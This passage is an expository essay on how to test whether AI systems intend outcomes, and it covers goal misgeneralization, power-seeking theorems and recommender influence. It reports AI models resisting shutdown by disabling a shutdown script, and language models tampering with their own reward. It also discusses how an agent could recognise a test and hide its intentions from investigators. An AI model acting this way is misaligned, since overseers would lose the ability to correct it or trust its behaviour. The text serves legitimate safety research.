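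The equivalence can fail when there are three or more policies, although the theorem does not limit their number. Daniel, the philanthropist who chose between two programmes and doing nothing, is an example. Under the original definition, he intends to support both schools and clinics, because comparing his choice with doing nothing is enough to show this. But in a behavioural test, he would switch to the other programme once the schools alone were guaranteed, so the test misses his intention to support the clinics.

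The published proof compares the actual policy with one alternative and does not show that the smallest sets match when there are several. An experimenter could avoid the problem by withdrawing the other programme, so Daniel can only keep his own or do nothing.

### What goes wrong without the assumptions

An agent that is not robustly optimal may not change its behaviour when an outcome is guaranteed. One example is the recommender that cannot observe the user's taste and pays a fee for each addictive item. If every user were certain to watch, "always comedy" would earn more than "always addictive". A robustly optimal program would then switch to comedy, but one that has learned to show addictive content whatever it observes would not. The test would therefore detect no intention to make users watch, even if training selected the policy entirely because users watched.

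The behavioural definition can also imply that a program intended an outcome when it did not. Suppose addictive content makes users late for work, which the program's utility ignores. If users were guaranteed to be late whatever the program showed, a robustly optimal program would still show the same content. A less reliable program that had never encountered users who were late for other reasons might react to the unfamiliar data by showing comedies instead. Under the behavioural definition, it would then have intended to make its users late.

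Ward and colleagues accept that the definition may attribute intentions to a very broad range of systems. For example, a thermostat turns on the heating but would leave it off if the room were certain to be warm anyway, so it behaviourally intends to warm the room. The better we can model a system as a rational agent, the more appropriate they consider the definition.

If the second assumption fails, the test can miss an intention because policies are tied. Without the fee, all the recommender's policies earn the same once every user is certain to watch, so the program loses nothing by continuing to show addictive content. An experimenter can break the tie by adding a small penalty for the suspected action, as the fee did.

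Even if both assumptions hold, the behavioural test still has the faults of additive intention. For instance, it implies that the cleaning robot mops the hallway in order to open the storeroom door.

Real systems are at best approximately optimal, so the theorem does not cover them, but a similar argument gives a weaker result. Suppose an agent's actual policy earns 1, and under any intervention the agent finds a policy within 0.1 of the best available. (This shortfall is called *regret*, which MacDermott and colleagues mention as a common measure of how well an agent adapts.) If the agent switches policy when we guarantee an outcome, the new policy must earn at least 0.9. If the new policy would have earned only 0.5 without the guarantee, then the guarantee added at least 0.4, which is good evidence of intention. But if it would have earned 0.95 anyway, the switch is not evidence of intention.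 Testing an imperfect agent is therefore most informative when its alternatives are clearly worse than its actual policy.

### Moving the coin

In the simple video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, its only source of reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested them with the coin in a random accessible place. The agents still skilfully reached the end of the level but generally ignored the coin. When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, agents were much better at pursuing the coin in tests.

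Counting coins would have been a poor way to discover this. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, reports that a standard agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The standard agent did not seek out the coin and kept moving to the right after passing it. The paper suggests that the agent's small advantage may have come from learning to avoid monsters and lava.

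Ward and colleagues conclude that the agent trained with the coin in one place did not intend to get it, because the agent still went to the end of the level when the coin was directly in front of it. They contrast this agent with others trained with coins in a range of places, which went to the coin wherever it was and so did intend to get it.

These conclusions are plausible, but the experiments did not quite run the definition's test. Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a different place, which does not guarantee that the agent gets it. Also, reaching the coin ended the episode in their training levels. If the same rule applied in testing, an agent that was given the coin would have stopped travelling, whatever it was pursuing. The experiments do show whether an agent changes course when its reward moves, which is good evidence about its goal, though not the evidence the definition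 requires.

A full test would also have to guarantee sets of outcomes. Ward and colleagues call this infeasible in practice, and even 20 possible outcomes form more than a million sets. If an agent still behaves the same way after we guarantee a single outcome, we learn only that this outcome was not a sufficient reason by itself, just as the tax deduction was not a sufficient reason for Alice.

Another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments shows why behaviour can be a better guide to intention than a system's internal estimates. Their agents had two components, an *actor* that chose moves and a *critic* that estimated future reward. The critic's estimate was highest near the wall at the end of the level and did not discernibly depend on whether a coin was visible. An investigator who took these estimates for the agent's utility would have concluded that the agent wanted to be next to the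 wall. But the agent had learned to move right, and when the researchers made the wall permeable, it went straight through each of the 114 times it got there.

In one experiment, a means seems to have become a goal in itself. An agent in a maze earned reward by opening chests, and each chest used up one key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In testing there were twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. An agent that valued keys only as a means to open chests would have stopped collecting them once it had enough for every chest.

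It is unclear how often training produces such results. *Goal Misgeneralization* collects examples from several kinds of system, but notes that many were designed to show the effect.

### Testing GPT-4 with added sentences

Ward and colleagues also applied the behavioural test to GPT-4, a language model that has since been superseded. They gave it a prompt, added a sentence that guaranteed some outcome, and checked whether the meaning of its answer changed. They wrote the prompts by hand and printed one exchange for each version, so the results are best read as illustrations of the method.

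In the first demonstration, a user thought they were having a heart attack and asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told them to get emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended to get the user to seek medical help, since it changed its answer once help was guaranteed.

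The same change could come from a system that had only learned to associate the mention of an ambulance with practical advice. To check this, a researcher could guarantee medical help without mentioning an ambulance, such as by saying that a doctor is in the room, or mention an ambulance without guaranteeing help, such as by saying that one drove past an hour ago. Language models also tend to vary their answers to the same prompt, so a proper experiment would have to measure how often the answer changes when nothing is guaranteed.

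In the second demonstration, Ward and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana" once. When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting and agreed if the user had already suggested a banana, but kept hinting if the user had suggested an apple. Because the researchers had given GPT-4 this goal, the result is mainly useful as a check that the method can detect a known goal.

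They then added an intermediate step by telling GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", and asked it to write out its reasoning. GPT-4 wrote that it had to get the user to say "monkey" first, and gave a hint about a fruit that monkeys like. Once the user had said "monkey", it moved on to "banana". We would expect this of an agent that intends an instrumental goal. But the prompt had described the intermediate step, so the demonstration does not show that GPT-4 would have found an instrumental goal on its own.

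### One changed answer, two explanations

Ward and colleagues themselves give the hardest case for the method. A user asks GPT-4 to translate a French text into English. The text contains instructions for making an explosive, and GPT-4 translates it. When the user also names the explosive and says they already know how to make it, GPT-4 refuses. Under the behavioural definition, GPT-4 intended the user to learn how to make the explosive, because it refused to translate once that knowledge was guaranteed.

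One explanation is that the added sentence changed GPT-4's understanding of the situation. It may have translated the text without identifying what the instructions were for, just as Louis ran over a pedestrian without realising it was his uncle. On this reading, the user's knowledge was an unintended result of the translation, and the test went wrong because the researchers' model did not match GPT-4's.

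The other explanation is that GPT-4 understood the text all along, but the added sentence changed the balance between its goals. Its training had rewarded both helpfulness and harmlessness, and the explicit mention of an explosive may have led it to give harmlessness more weight. Ward and colleagues say that GPT-4 may then have intended to instruct the user. But the changed answer would not be evidence for this, because the equivalence theorem compares policies under one fixed utility function. If the sentence changed the utility function, the two answers effectively come from different agents.

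Two further prompts would help show why GPT-4 refused. One would name the explosive without claiming that the user knew how to make it. The other would say that the user already understood the text, without naming its subject. If GPT-4 refused the first request and accepted the second, that would mean the name caused the original refusal and the claim about the user's knowledge made no difference.

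This would still not show whether the name informed GPT-4 or shifted its priorities. A researcher could ask GPT-4 in a separate conversation what the text describes. If it could not tell, the name would be more likely to have informed it. A correct answer would give some support to the explanation that the name shifted its priorities, although a model may identify a subject when asked and still not take it into account while translating.

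### How closely real systems fit the assumptions

Ward and colleagues say GPT-4 was arguably close to robustly optimal because it adapted to changes in its prompt and handled a wide range of tasks. They also cite a result by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that an approximately optimal policy oracle encodes an approximate causal model of its environment. This supports using a model of the world in place of the agent's beliefs, because an agent that adapts well to many different changes must have roughly correct beliefs about what causes what.

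The result does not apply to a system that adapts badly, though, and a language model might adapt well to changes in a programming task but badly to changes in a medical one. Ward and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that it is unclear how far language models use a causal model in a robustly optimal way.

Langosco and colleagues tried to measure how goal-directed a system is. They compared the hypothesis that a system moving around a small grid is heading for a particular square with the hypothesis that it is following a rule that need not serve any goal. They then calculated how probable the system's path would be under each hypothesis. The probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 for a policy that reliably went to the wrong square and 0.0674 for one that got stuck when its starting position changed. The method therefore distinguished the pursuit of a wrong goal from a loss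 of ability. But it requires a list of candidate goals and a prior probability for each, and the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness*, a 2024 paper by Matt MacDermott and others, uses a related idea. As Rajcic and Søgaard describe it, a decision is goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that we can predict the decision well by assuming it optimises that function. A mouse that wanders at random through a maze gets the lowest score for pursuing cheese, and one that always makes the uniquely best move gets the highest.

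Unlike a guarantee, such a score doesn't separate goals from side effects. Suppose the shortest route to the cheese crosses a switch that turns on a lamp. Until the mouse reaches the switch, its moves fit the goal of lighting the lamp as well as they fit the goal of reaching the cheese. To find out whether the lamp mattered, we could turn it on in advance and see whether the mouse still took that route.

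Rajcic and Søgaard also describe a 2025 paper by Tom Everitt and others on the goal-directedness of large language models. The paper estimates a model's capabilities in controlled environments, calculates the best performance those capabilities allow, and then assesses how readily the model uses them on a task. A similar step would improve the behavioural test for intention. If a language model carries on after we guarantee an outcome, it may never have intended that outcome, or it may have failed to work out that its action was now pointless. Measuring its ability to draw such conclusions separately would help to tell which.

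### Whether goals depend on the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. In their view, a measurement shows only how well a formal model fits a system, and several interpretations may be equally valid if each predicts the system's behaviour in its own context.

Their main argument is that a goal can be described more or less finely, and behaviour doesn't show which description is right. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and it might want to eat now or later. The mouse's run fits all of these descriptions, and we can always invent more. Behavioural intention has the same problem, because someone has to choose which outcomes to guarantee. We can't settle the matter with an agreed definition of intention either, since *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) calls consensus on a formal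 definition an open problem. It notes that a standard textbook on multiagent systems, by Shoham and Leyton-Brown, described the attempt to find one as "the road to hell".

They add that the usual models work poorly with several agents. If two mice are racing for the cheese and one moves away from it, that mouse may be bluffing or just bad at following the scent. To tell which, we have to know what each mouse expects of the other, and the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

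The best reply is that intention is relative to a choice of variables, but that this doesn't make it a matter of opinion. A car's speed is relative to a frame of reference, but people who agree on the frame can measure it and get the same answer. MacDermott and colleagues' view that agency is relative to the variables in a model can be read the same way. Once we have specified an outcome, a way of guaranteeing it and what counts as a change of policy, it is a matter of fact whether the agent changes its policy.

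Experiments can also often distinguish between finer descriptions of a goal. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. Excluding cases where it had to pass through the line to reach the gem, it went for the gem 89% of the time. The agent's behaviour in training fitted the goals of reaching yellow things and reaching lines equally well, but the test result supported the first. If no possible experiment could distinguish two descriptions, they would predict the same behaviour in every circumstance, and a safety researcher would have little reason to care which was correct.

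When there are several agents, we can hold the others' policies fixed and ask what one agent intends. The answer then depends on those policies, which seems right, since whether a move is a bluff depends on what the opponent would do.

The reply also helps with the Q-learning system that shows inflammatory posts, where the user's agitation is intended on one diagram and a side effect on the other. The diagrams correspond to two different experiments. In one, we guarantee that the user will be agitated but don't retrain the system, and it continues to choose inflammatory posts. In the other, we retrain it with the guarantee in place, and training no longer favours them. Each experiment has a definite result, although people may still disagree about which one matters for blame or regulation.

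Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using such measures as practical heuristics, as long as researchers make their modelling assumptions clear and apply the methods only in suitable settings. Their objection therefore counts against the idea that a system has one true goal that can be discovered, but is much weaker against the narrower claim that a system would have acted differently if a particular outcome had been guaranteed.

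### Deception that nobody designed

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, a recent proposal for governing research, shows why it matters which system we test. It sets out four risk levels for research on deceptive AI, with more safeguards at each higher level. To decide which research the scheme covers, it uses a definition of deception from a 2023 paper by Ward and others. One agent deceives another if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other believes something false, and the first agent does not believe it. Belief, like intention, has a behavioural test. An agent believes something if it acts as though it is true and would act differently if it observed that it was false.

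The proposal assesses intent at the design level, which fits poorly with its concern about deception that no developer planned. One of its eight case studies involves language models that learned simple ways of gaming their objectives and then tampered with their own reward, without being explicitly trained to do so. The proposal puts this research at the highest risk level. But if the intent must come from the design, the models' behaviour may not count as deception.

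Testing the trained model would avoid this problem. An investigator could ensure that the model's overseer already holds the false belief, let the model know this, and see whether it still takes steps to mislead the overseer.

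## Testing for an intention to gain power or resources

To find out whether a system is trying to gain power, an investigator could guarantee it that power and see whether its behaviour changes. Some AI safety researchers think they can partly predict the result. If Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis applies to power, a capable agent will probably pursue money, computing resources, permissions and continued operation whatever its final goal is. Several researchers have proved formal versions of this claim, but others dispute how much the proofs show about real systems.

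### How many goals favour keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) responded to the suspicion that people who talk about power-seeking AI are merely projecting human instincts onto machines. It studied *Markov decision processes*, in which an agent moves from state to state and collects a reward in each. The agent maximises its total reward, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less.

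In their main example, the agent starts by choosing between two rooms and a shutdown state, which it can never leave. The right-hand room contains two states, and the agent can stay in either or move between them. The left-hand room is similar, but the agent can stay in only one of its states and has to leave the other at the next step.

The power of a state *s* is the agent's average ability to earn reward from there on, across many possible reward functions *R*:

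$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big].$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the highest discounted total reward the agent can get starting from *s*. The formula subtracts the reward for *s* because the agent is already there and cannot change that reward. The fraction in front turns the discounted total into an average per step.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The shutdown state then has a power of 1/2, the average reward of a single state. In the right-hand room, the agent can stay in whichever state has the higher reward, so its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two rewards. In the left-hand room, a very patient agent has a power of about 0.58, because there is one state it can't stay in and can occupy at most every other step.

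These figures depend on how likely each reward function is. If only the shutdown state gives a reward, that state has the most power. To avoid relying on one distribution, Turner and colleagues take any reward function and consider every way of reassigning its rewards to the states. Suppose one state offers a relabelled copy of another state's options, and possibly others. They prove that the first state has more power than the second under at least as many reassignments as it has less. They also prove that moving towards the larger set of options tends to be optimal, provided the agent has no other way to reach the states in question. In the example, most reward functions therefore favour the right-hand room over the left-hand one, and either room over shutdown.

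"Most" here means at least half. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises the figure to at least three quarters for avoiding shutdown in a similar example, if the agent maximises its average reward over unlimited time. Such an agent heads for the best state it can stay in. It can stay in four states, including shutdown, so shutdown is the best in only one reassignment out of four. The fraction could be tiny in environments with many more states. The paper suggests that perhaps one reward function in a million would make it optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately.

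All of this concerns optimal policies. Turner and colleagues left trained systems for future work and made no claim about when AI systems might seek power on a large scale. They also conjectured that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

### When one position gives more power than another

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) drops the assumption that an agent collects rewards step by step. Its agents face a decision tree that ends in one of several outcomes, and they care only about which outcome they reach. Each strategy gives the agent a *lottery*, a probability for each outcome. An agent is more powerful when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

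Tarsney represents ignorance about an agent's final goals by giving the agent a random utility function. Any assignment of utilities to outcomes is as likely as one with the same utilities in a different order, no region of possible utility functions has zero probability, and the agent almost certainly prefers some outcomes to others. He then asks how such an agent would choose between two positions, under four definitions of when one position gives more power than the other.

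| The more powerful position offers | How likely the random agent is to choose it |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the other offers, and more | More likely than the other, but not certain |
| A range that extends beyond the other's in every direction | Almost certain |
| A relabelled copy of the other's lotteries, and more | At least as likely as the other |
| A range that extends in every direction beyond a relabelled copy of the other's | More likely than the other, but not certain |

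Survival roughly fits the top row. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and with some idealisation it could have had the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing. Free information fits too, because an agent can always ignore what it learns. Money or computing resources may extend an agent's range in every direction if they help it whatever its goal is. In that case, almost any agent would accept a small loss or risk to get them.

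But few real choices look like this. Taking one job usually means giving up another, and each opens possibilities that the other closes. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power could predict the choices of random agents. His proof works for three or more outcomes. With four, it compares two positions. In one, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. In the other, it can raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving the other three with 1/6 each.

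An agent that is easy to please assigns a utility of 1 to three outcomes and 0 to the fourth. Its expected utility is 1 if it rules out the bad outcome and 5/6 if it makes a good one more likely. An agent that is hard to please assigns a utility of 1 to one outcome and 0 to the other three. Its expected utility is 1/3 if it rules out a bad outcome and 1/2 if it makes the good one more likely. Which position counts as more powerful therefore depends on what the agent wants, but the theory was supposed to avoid that dependence.

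The difficulty matters less when an agent is close to absolute power. An agent with absolute power could bring about any outcome with certainty, and no agent that maximises expected utility could do better. Tarsney therefore thinks convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. It may predict relatively little about agents in a world where many others hold power and pursuing it is risky.

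One agent's power, in his sense, need not reduce anyone else's. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would go along with anyone else's suggestion, each has absolute power over the toppings. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't defer to each other.

### From useful to pursued

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates three claims that discussions of convergence often combine. The first is that power helps with a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of agents pursue power. This doesn't follow from the first, because agents have several goals and will not sacrifice all the others for one. For example, the money in a bank would help someone achieve many of their goals, but it doesn't follow that they would rob the bank if they could get away with it. The third and strongest claim is that many agents would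 pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Thorstad argues that the case for existential risk from power-seeking AI needs the third claim, and that the leading arguments do not establish it.

Part of Thorstad's complaint is that the theorems don't address whether a system would try to disempower humanity. Avoiding shutdown would help a system that was already trying, but it doesn't show that a system would try. An agent can also be in a good position to achieve its goals when what it wants is to save the whales. An agent that keeps its options open might even have a reason not to disempower people. Thorstad reports an argument by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow that disempowering people could close off options by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with.

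He also objects to counting reassignments of rewards. Suppose we replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely around Dreamland but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If it has twelve states and the agent can stay in any of them, Dreamland contains twelve of the fifteen states where the agent could settle, so it contains the best one in 80% of reassignments, assuming no ties.

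If agents would go to Dreamland, designers could solve the shutdown problem by building one. A sophisticated agent seems more likely to regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same and treat Dreamland like shutdown. But then the number of states doesn't reliably predict behaviour, which is equally a problem for the original result. I find this objection to the counting argument persuasive, though it doesn't affect the simpler point that a robot can't fetch coffee once someone has switched it off.

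Thorstad's last objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. Someone who would help an old lady across the road might want to rob her if we swapped the values they place on the two outcomes, but that does not mean they came close to being a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible crimes increases the number of rearrangements that would lead to crime, without making the person any more likely to commit one. Whether an AI system could easily have had other values depends on how its designers trained it, which the theorems do not model.

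He is fairly optimistic about training. He told GPT-4o, a language model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is evidence that the model could recognise an unacceptable plan when someone described it, but weaker evidence of what a system would do during a long task when nobody has pointed out the moral problem.

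*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues for convergence without counting goals. It treats the possibility of human override as a disadvantage to an agent whatever its goal, and derives the direction of the incentive from assumptions about persistence. But it accepts Gallow's point that knowing the direction of an incentive without its magnitude isn't enough to predict what an agent will do.

### Restating the claim with control incentives

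In terms of causal models, the convergence claim is that, for a wide range of tasks, there is a control incentive on variables such as whether the agent is running, how much computing power it has and which permissions it holds. Carey suggests viewing Omohundro's hypothesis about survival and computing power as a hypothesis about undesired control incentives.

We could make the claim exact by fixing an environment and finding the proportion of utility functions that produce the incentive. The result would depend on which tasks we included and how much weight we gave each. A survey of the tasks companies assign to AI systems would be more informative here than a count of every mathematically possible task.

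The count would also need to record which value of the variable benefits the agent. For example, a device that scores 1 by switching itself off at midnight and 0 by staying on has a control incentive on whether it is running, even though it benefits from stopping. We should count only tasks in which the agent benefits from staying on if the claim is about survival.

We could not infer what a given agent intends even from a complete count. The agent may have learned a poor policy, or getting the resource may interfere too much with its other goals. It may also get the resource as a side effect of doing something else.

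### A permission at three prices

Suppose an agent has a task worth 10 and succeeds with probability 0.6. It can obtain an extra permission, which subtracts 1 from its utility but raises its probability of success to 0.9. There are three settings: the agent succeeds with or without the permission (probability 0.6), succeeds only with it (0.3), or fails either way (0.1).

Obtaining the permission earns 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8, and abstaining earns 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the agent obtains it. If we guarantee the permission, abstaining earns 9. The guarantee removes the agent's reason to obtain the permission, so by this test the agent intends to gain it. More exactly, it intends this in the setting where the permission decides whether the task succeeds, because guaranteeing it in that setting alone raises the value of abstaining to 9.

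Subtractive intention gives the same result. If the agent paid for the permission but did not receive it, it would earn 6 − 1 = 5, less than the 6 it would earn by abstaining.

If the cost rises to 4, obtaining the permission would earn the agent 9 − 4 = 5, so it abstains and earns 6. It does not intend to gain the permission, since it doesn't try to. But if only the permission changed, as though the agent had obtained it, the agent would earn 9 instead of 6. The control incentive therefore remains, and its size of 3 does not depend on the cost.

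This resembles Thorstad's bank robbery example. The cost of 4 could be a fee, or it could represent how strongly the agent objects to breaking a rule. A designer who found only that the permission was useful could not tell whether the agent would take it.

In another version, the agent gets the permission without intending to. Suppose it cannot do the task without a tool, and installing the tool subtracts 4 from its utility and gives it the permission. Its utility is 9 − 4 = 5 if it installs the tool and 0 if it doesn't. If we guaranteed only the permission, its utility without the tool would still be 0. If we guaranteed only the tool, its utility would be 6 without installing anything, so the tool is a smallest set by itself. The agent would also install the tool even if doing so didn't give it the permission, for a utility of 2. By either definition of intention, it intends to get the tool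 but not the permission.

| Situation | Does the agent gain the permission? | Does it intend to? | Effect of the permission on utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission costs 1 | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Permission costs 4 | No | No | 3 |
| Permission comes with a tool that costs 4 | Yes | No | 3 |

An investigator who checks only for a control incentive gets the same answer in every row, and checking only whether the agent gained the permission would not distinguish the agent that wanted the permission from the one that wanted the tool.

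### Guaranteeing the resource and guaranteeing the task

An agent that intends to gain a resource may want it for the task or for its own sake. A second guarantee can help to show which. The table gives the expected results for an agent that responds optimally to both guarantees.

| Role of the resource | If we guarantee the resource | If we guarantee the task's success |
|---|---|---|
| Means to the task | The agent stops acquiring it but still does the task | The agent stops acquiring it |
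| Final goal | The agent stops acquiring it | The agent goes on acquiring it |
| Side effect | The agent goes on doing what produces it | The agent stops if it was acting for the sake of the task, and otherwise goes on |

In the original permission example, if success is guaranteed, the agent gets 10 by abstaining and 9 by obtaining the permission, so it abstains. Suppose instead that the permission does not help with the task but the agent values having it at 2. The agent then gets 6 + 2 − 1 = 7 by obtaining it and 6 by abstaining. If success is guaranteed, the agent gets 11 by obtaining it and 10 by abstaining, so it still obtains the permission.

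An agent can value a resource both for its usefulness and for its own sake. Suppose the permission adds 3 through the task and the agent also values it at 2 for its own sake. If the permission costs 1, the agent would still obtain it when success is guaranteed, and we might overlook its usefulness for the task. If it costs 4, the agent would obtain it in ordinary circumstances, where it gets 7 with the permission and 6 without, but not when success is guaranteed, where it gets 8 with the permission and 10 without. Repeating the test at several costs can therefore reveal both reasons and roughly how strong each is.

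An agent that keeps acquiring a resource after completing its task may want the resource for its own sake, or it may be saving it for a later task or for a goal the investigator has not considered. The maze agent that collected more keys than it could use seemed to value keys in themselves, partly because the maze offered no other use for them. Other uses are much harder to rule out for money or computing power.

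Because a language model's answers vary, the investigator has to compare frequencies. Suppose a model obtains the permission in 80 of 100 ordinary runs, in 15 of 100 when the permission is guaranteed, and in 20 of 100 when success at the task is guaranteed. This would be good evidence that the permission was mainly a means to the task. The investigator should also include 100 runs with a similarly worded guarantee of something irrelevant. If the model obtained the permission in 78 of those, the difference from 80 could easily be chance, but if it did so in only 20, it might be reacting to the wording of any guarantee.

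### What can spoil the tests

Guaranteeing an agent a resource means fixing how much it has, not just giving it some. Suppose an agent would ordinarily acquire 50 units of computing power. If we give it 20 units and it acquires another 30, this does not show that it had no interest in computing power. We would have to fix its total at 50 whatever it did, so that trying to acquire more would change nothing. This may be hard to do with money or influence outside a simulation.

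The agent also has to believe the guarantee. Suppose that after we guarantee the permission, the agent assigns probability *q* to having it even if it abstains. In the original example, abstaining is then worth 6 + 3*q*, and obtaining the permission is worth 8, so the agent changes its behaviour only if *q* is at least 2/3. An agent that thinks the guarantee is as likely to be false as true will still obtain the permission. Letting the agent use the permission before it chooses would help, because it could then see that the guarantee is true.

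A harder problem is that the agent may recognise the test. Thorstad acknowledges that systems with misaligned goals may have a reason to deceive people about them. If an agent knows that a change in behaviour would reveal its intention, it can still act to obtain the permission after we have guaranteed it. This lowers its utility from 9 to 8, which is worthwhile if revealing what it wants would lower its utility by more than 1. It could also abstain throughout the experiment, which would lower its utility by 2 in the ordinary condition and leave the investigator with no acquisition to explain.

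If an agent might recognise a test, its not responding to a guarantee is weak evidence that it lacks the intention. One remedy is to make the guarantee part of ordinary work. For example, a company could randomly give some copies of an agent the permission from the start and compare their behaviour with that of the other copies over several weeks. Random assignment matters because, if managers chose which copies got the permission, those copies might also have easier or more important tasks.

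Finally, the guarantee may change the agent's goals as well as its circumstances. This may have happened when GPT-4 refused to translate a text after a user named the explosive that the text described. A message that promises a system unlimited computing power might lead it to treat the situation as an emergency or a game, so the investigator should check that the rest of the system's behaviour stays the same.

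### Resources acquired now for use later

An agent often acquires power long before using it, so its reason for acquiring power may depend on decisions it has not yet made. In the simplest version of this problem, Carey's combination lock, turning one dial correctly is useful only if the other is also correct. The permission works the same way if we treat obtaining it and using it as separate decisions.

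Suppose the agent first decides whether to obtain the permission and then picks a method. Obtaining the permission reduces its utility by 1. The ordinary method succeeds with probability 0.6 whether or not the agent has the permission. The privileged method succeeds with probability 0.9 with the permission and always fails without it. If the agent will use the ordinary method regardless, the permission doesn't affect its chance of success, so there is no control incentive on the permission at the earlier decision. If it will use the privileged method regardless, having the permission raises its expected utility from 0 to 9, before subtracting the 1 for obtaining it.

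Carey distinguishes four claims about an incentive at one decision. The incentive might be present under every policy the agent could follow at its other decisions, under every optimal policy, under at least one optimal policy, or under at least one policy. Each claim implies the next. In this example, every optimal policy obtains the permission and then uses the privileged method, so the incentive is present under all of them. It is not present under every policy, because a badly trained agent might always use the ordinary method.

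A system that is still learning may ignore the permission and not respond to any guarantee if it has not yet learned the privileged method. Further training on the later step could lead it to start seeking the permission, even if its training on the earlier step did not change, so an investigator would have to repeat the test.

The single-decision graphical test can still rule out incentives. If the path is missing when we treat the other decisions as chance variables, even the weakest of Carey's four claims is false. For example, a designer could leave every choice of method to a separate system that has no information about permissions and no access to tools that depend on them. The permission would then have no path to the task's success, and if it had no other path to utility, the agent would have no control incentive on it at any decision. But if the path exists, we still have to examine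 the policies themselves.

### Resistance to shutdown

Researchers have discussed staying switched on more than any other resource an AI system might seek. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave AI models a series of questions and a command for moving to the next one. Partway through, they told the models that the next use of the command would run a script to shut them down. They counted a model as resisting shutdown if it still answered later questions. They concluded that resistance may arise, and be difficult to eliminate, in some leading systems and situations.

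*Revisiting the shutdown problem* interprets the results more cautiously. It accepts that the experiment suggests some systems may already resist shutdown in some situations, but says most of the results for twelve of the models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. It also distinguishes the claim that some current systems resist shutdown from the much stronger claim that, without substantial intervention, future systems will resist it when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe.

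By this measure, the experiment did not establish intention as defined. Answering later questions shows that a model avoided shutdown, but not why. Its goal might have been to answer the remaining questions, or to stay on for its own sake. It might also have misunderstood the warning, or changed the script to fix an apparent fault. In that case, staying on could have been a side effect.

The two guarantees could help to distinguish these explanations. Suppose two questions remain, each worth 1 to a model, and disabling the script reduces its total by 0.5. The model then gets 1.5 by disabling the script and 0 by allowing shutdown. If another system were certain to answer the remaining questions and the model valued those answers as much as its own, allowing shutdown would give it 2, so it would no longer interfere. A model that valued only staying on, at 1, would still disable the script under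 this guarantee, because doing so would give it 0.5 rather than 0. Either model would leave the script alone if it knew that the script could not shut it down. A model that was trying to fix an apparent fault might still change the script.

Rewriting the instructions could change what the models are trying to achieve, so it would not show what they intended before. For example, a researcher might tell the models that shutting down takes priority over answering questions, and find that they stop resisting shutdown. This result would be useful to a developer and might show that the original instructions were unclear, but the models' earlier intentions would remain unknown.

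A model's written reasoning can provide clues, but it has to be tested too. Suppose a model writes that it needs to stay on and then disables the script. The investigator could delete that sentence, have the model continue from the same point many times, and compare how often it disables the script with and without the sentence. A large difference would mean the sentence affected the action. If there were no difference, the model might still have intended to stay on, because its reasons for acting may not depend on that sentence. To find out, the investigator would still have to guarantee that the model would stay on and see whether it left the script alone.

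## Influence over people, and objectives that remove the reason for it

People's beliefs and preferences can help an AI system achieve its objective, just as money or computing power can. In Carey's main safety example, a program recommends posts to a user and earns utility from clicks. Its designers want it to match posts to the user's interests, but not to show polarising posts that make the user's clicks more predictable.

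In the diagram, one arrow runs directly from the posts to clicks, because people click on what interests them. The posts also affect the user's opinions, which affect clicks. Opinions therefore lie on a path from the decision to utility, so under the graphical test the agent can have a control incentive on them and can intend to influence them.

To see how both can arise, suppose the program chooses one of three feeds for a user with moderate opinions. Only the polarising feed makes the user partisan, and partisan users click more on everything. The numbers are not in Carey's version.

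| Feed | Clicks if the user stays moderate | Clicks if the user becomes partisan |
|---|---|---|
| Random posts | 2 | 5 |
| Posts matched to the user's interests | 6 | 9 |
| Polarising posts | 4 | 8 |

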